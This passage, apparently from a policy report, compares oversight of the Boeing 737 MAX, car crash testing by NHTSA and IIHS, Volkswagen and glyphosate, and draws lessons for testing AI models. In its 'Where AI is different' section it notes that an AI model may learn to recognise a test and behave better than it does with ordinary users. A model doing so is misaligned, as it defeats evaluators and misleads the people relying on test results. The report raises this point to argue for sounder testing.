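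Investigators for the Democratic majority on a House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. The investigators also found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the agency did not hear of it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

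But the FAA's own staff made serious mistakes too. After the first crash, they estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Taking the work away from Boeing would have removed one conflict of interest, but it would not have made those managers more willing to resist the company's objections.

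A separate committee appointed by the Transportation Department was less critical. In January 2020, it considered the delegation system sound overall and recommended improving it. Congress largely took that approach later that year. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and it is illegal for companies to interfere with those employees' official work. The FAA also took over the final certification of each new MAX in 2019 and returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025.

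The clearest loss of trust was among other governments. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgment of American planes. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, but Europe's aviation agency completed its own review before clearing it two months later. These expert regulators stopped accepting the FAA's findings on trust once they learned how little of the critical work the FAA had done or understood.

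### Two American crash-test programmes

Two American crash-test programmes have worked side by side for about thirty years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a government agency, began crashing new cars in the late 1970s so that the public could compare them. It designs the tests and buys the cars with public money, though private contractors run many of the tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, began publishing its own crash ratings in 1995. Insurers have a reason to want honest results, because safer cars should mean smaller claims.

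NHTSA and IIHS each designed tests partly around the other's. NHTSA's original test drove the whole front of a car into a flat wall, which was a good way to compare seat belts and airbags. IIHS chose a crash that involved only 40% of the front, which puts more strain on the car's structure. NHTSA added side-impact ratings in the late 1990s, using a moving barrier about as high as the front of an ordinary car. In 2003 IIHS introduced a side test with a taller barrier, because Americans were buying more pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles.

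IIHS's research also influenced government rules, though it was rarely the only reason for them. In 2004 IIHS and NHTSA both published studies suggesting that electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, prevented many fatal crashes. NHTSA issued a rule requiring it in 2007. Congress had already ordered a review of roof strength when IIHS reported in 2008 that stronger roofs reduced injuries. The next year NHTSA doubled the load that the roofs of most passenger vehicles had to withstand, from 1.5 to 3 times the vehicle's weight. IIHS required four times the vehicle's weight for its top rating.

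IIHS also caught carmakers preparing for its own tests. In 2012 it introduced a crash test that hit only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers soon did much better, but in 2016 IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had strengthened mainly the side they expected IIHS to test, so IIHS began rating the passenger side too.

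Unlike other testers, the state can make safety compulsory. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can test them and order recalls. IIHS can only give a bad rating, which may still reduce a company's sales. ABC News contrasted NHTSA's published crash tests and national standards with the voluntary testing of AI models. Carmakers advertise good ratings from either body, which suggests they expect buyers to believe both. This does not show which one buyers would believe if the two disagreed.

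### Finding a problem and being able to act on it

The body that produced the evidence, the one that raised the alarm and the one that could force a change were often different.

| Case | Who produced the main safety evidence | Who raised the alarm | Who could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | Laboratories that companies paid | IARC and later the Ramazzini Institute, though regulators disagree with them | The Commission and member states |
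| Volkswagen | Volkswagen | A nonprofit and a university | The EPA and California's regulator |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Crash investigators | The FAA and foreign regulators |
| Car crashworthiness | Carmakers, NHTSA and IIHS | NHTSA and IIHS | NHTSA |

This pattern partly supports both sides of the argument over AI. Outsiders noticed things that regulators had missed, which is a good reason to let nonprofits and universities test models. But a university could not have kept Volkswagen's cars off the market. The cases show that the state needs enough skill to check someone else's result, as California's engineers did when they tested the repaired cars, though not that it has to run the first test itself to act.

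Several things mattered besides who owned the tester. Re-checks exposed Volkswagen's useless repair and the weak passenger sides of carmakers' vehicles because the testers changed the method or tested again after the company had responded. Re-checks also caught the CDC's faulty coronavirus test kits. Publishing results gave other people the chance to notice a problem, but someone still had to follow it up, which Europe failed to do with its road measurements.

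Of the four cases, the 737 MAX is the best evidence against delegating official judgments to a company's own employees. It is weaker evidence for full state testing, because the FAA also made mistakes when it had the facts. All four cases provide some evidence of how experts and companies responded to findings, but very little about whom ordinary people believed.

### Where AI is different

Car and pesticide testers have agreed on many of their methods. Two competent laboratories can crash the same model of car at the same speed and expect similar results, and they can later check whether the test predicted what happens in real crashes. IIHS found that drivers of cars with its best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with its worst. AI testers have no similar record for checking a test of whether a model can help someone with biological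 weapons.

A fixed method would also have a drawback for AI, as it did for cars. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and then behave better than it would with ordinary users. AI testers therefore have even more reason than emissions testers to vary their methods, though doing so makes results harder to compare from year to year.

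The older products also changed slowly. The West Virginia researchers could test one Jetta and learn something about hundreds of thousands of similar cars that would stay on the road for years. Glyphosate has been the same molecule since it went on sale in the 1970s, so a two-year study in rats was still relevant when it ended. A two-year study of an AI model would probably outlast the product. The EU could apply its pesticide rules on notifying and publishing studies to AI, but a six-month delay before reconsidering an application would take up much of a model's commercial life.

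Most importantly, the regulators in all four cases had legal powers that most AI testers lack. EFSA can treat an application as invalid if a study is missing, the FAA can ground a plane, and NHTSA can order a recall. The main exception among AI testers is the EU's AI Office, which can require information from developers. If a university found and published a dangerous flaw in an AI model, the developer could do what Volkswagen did in December 2014 and announce that a software update had fixed the problem. In most countries, no official would have the right to check that claim or to hold back the next model until the company told the truth.
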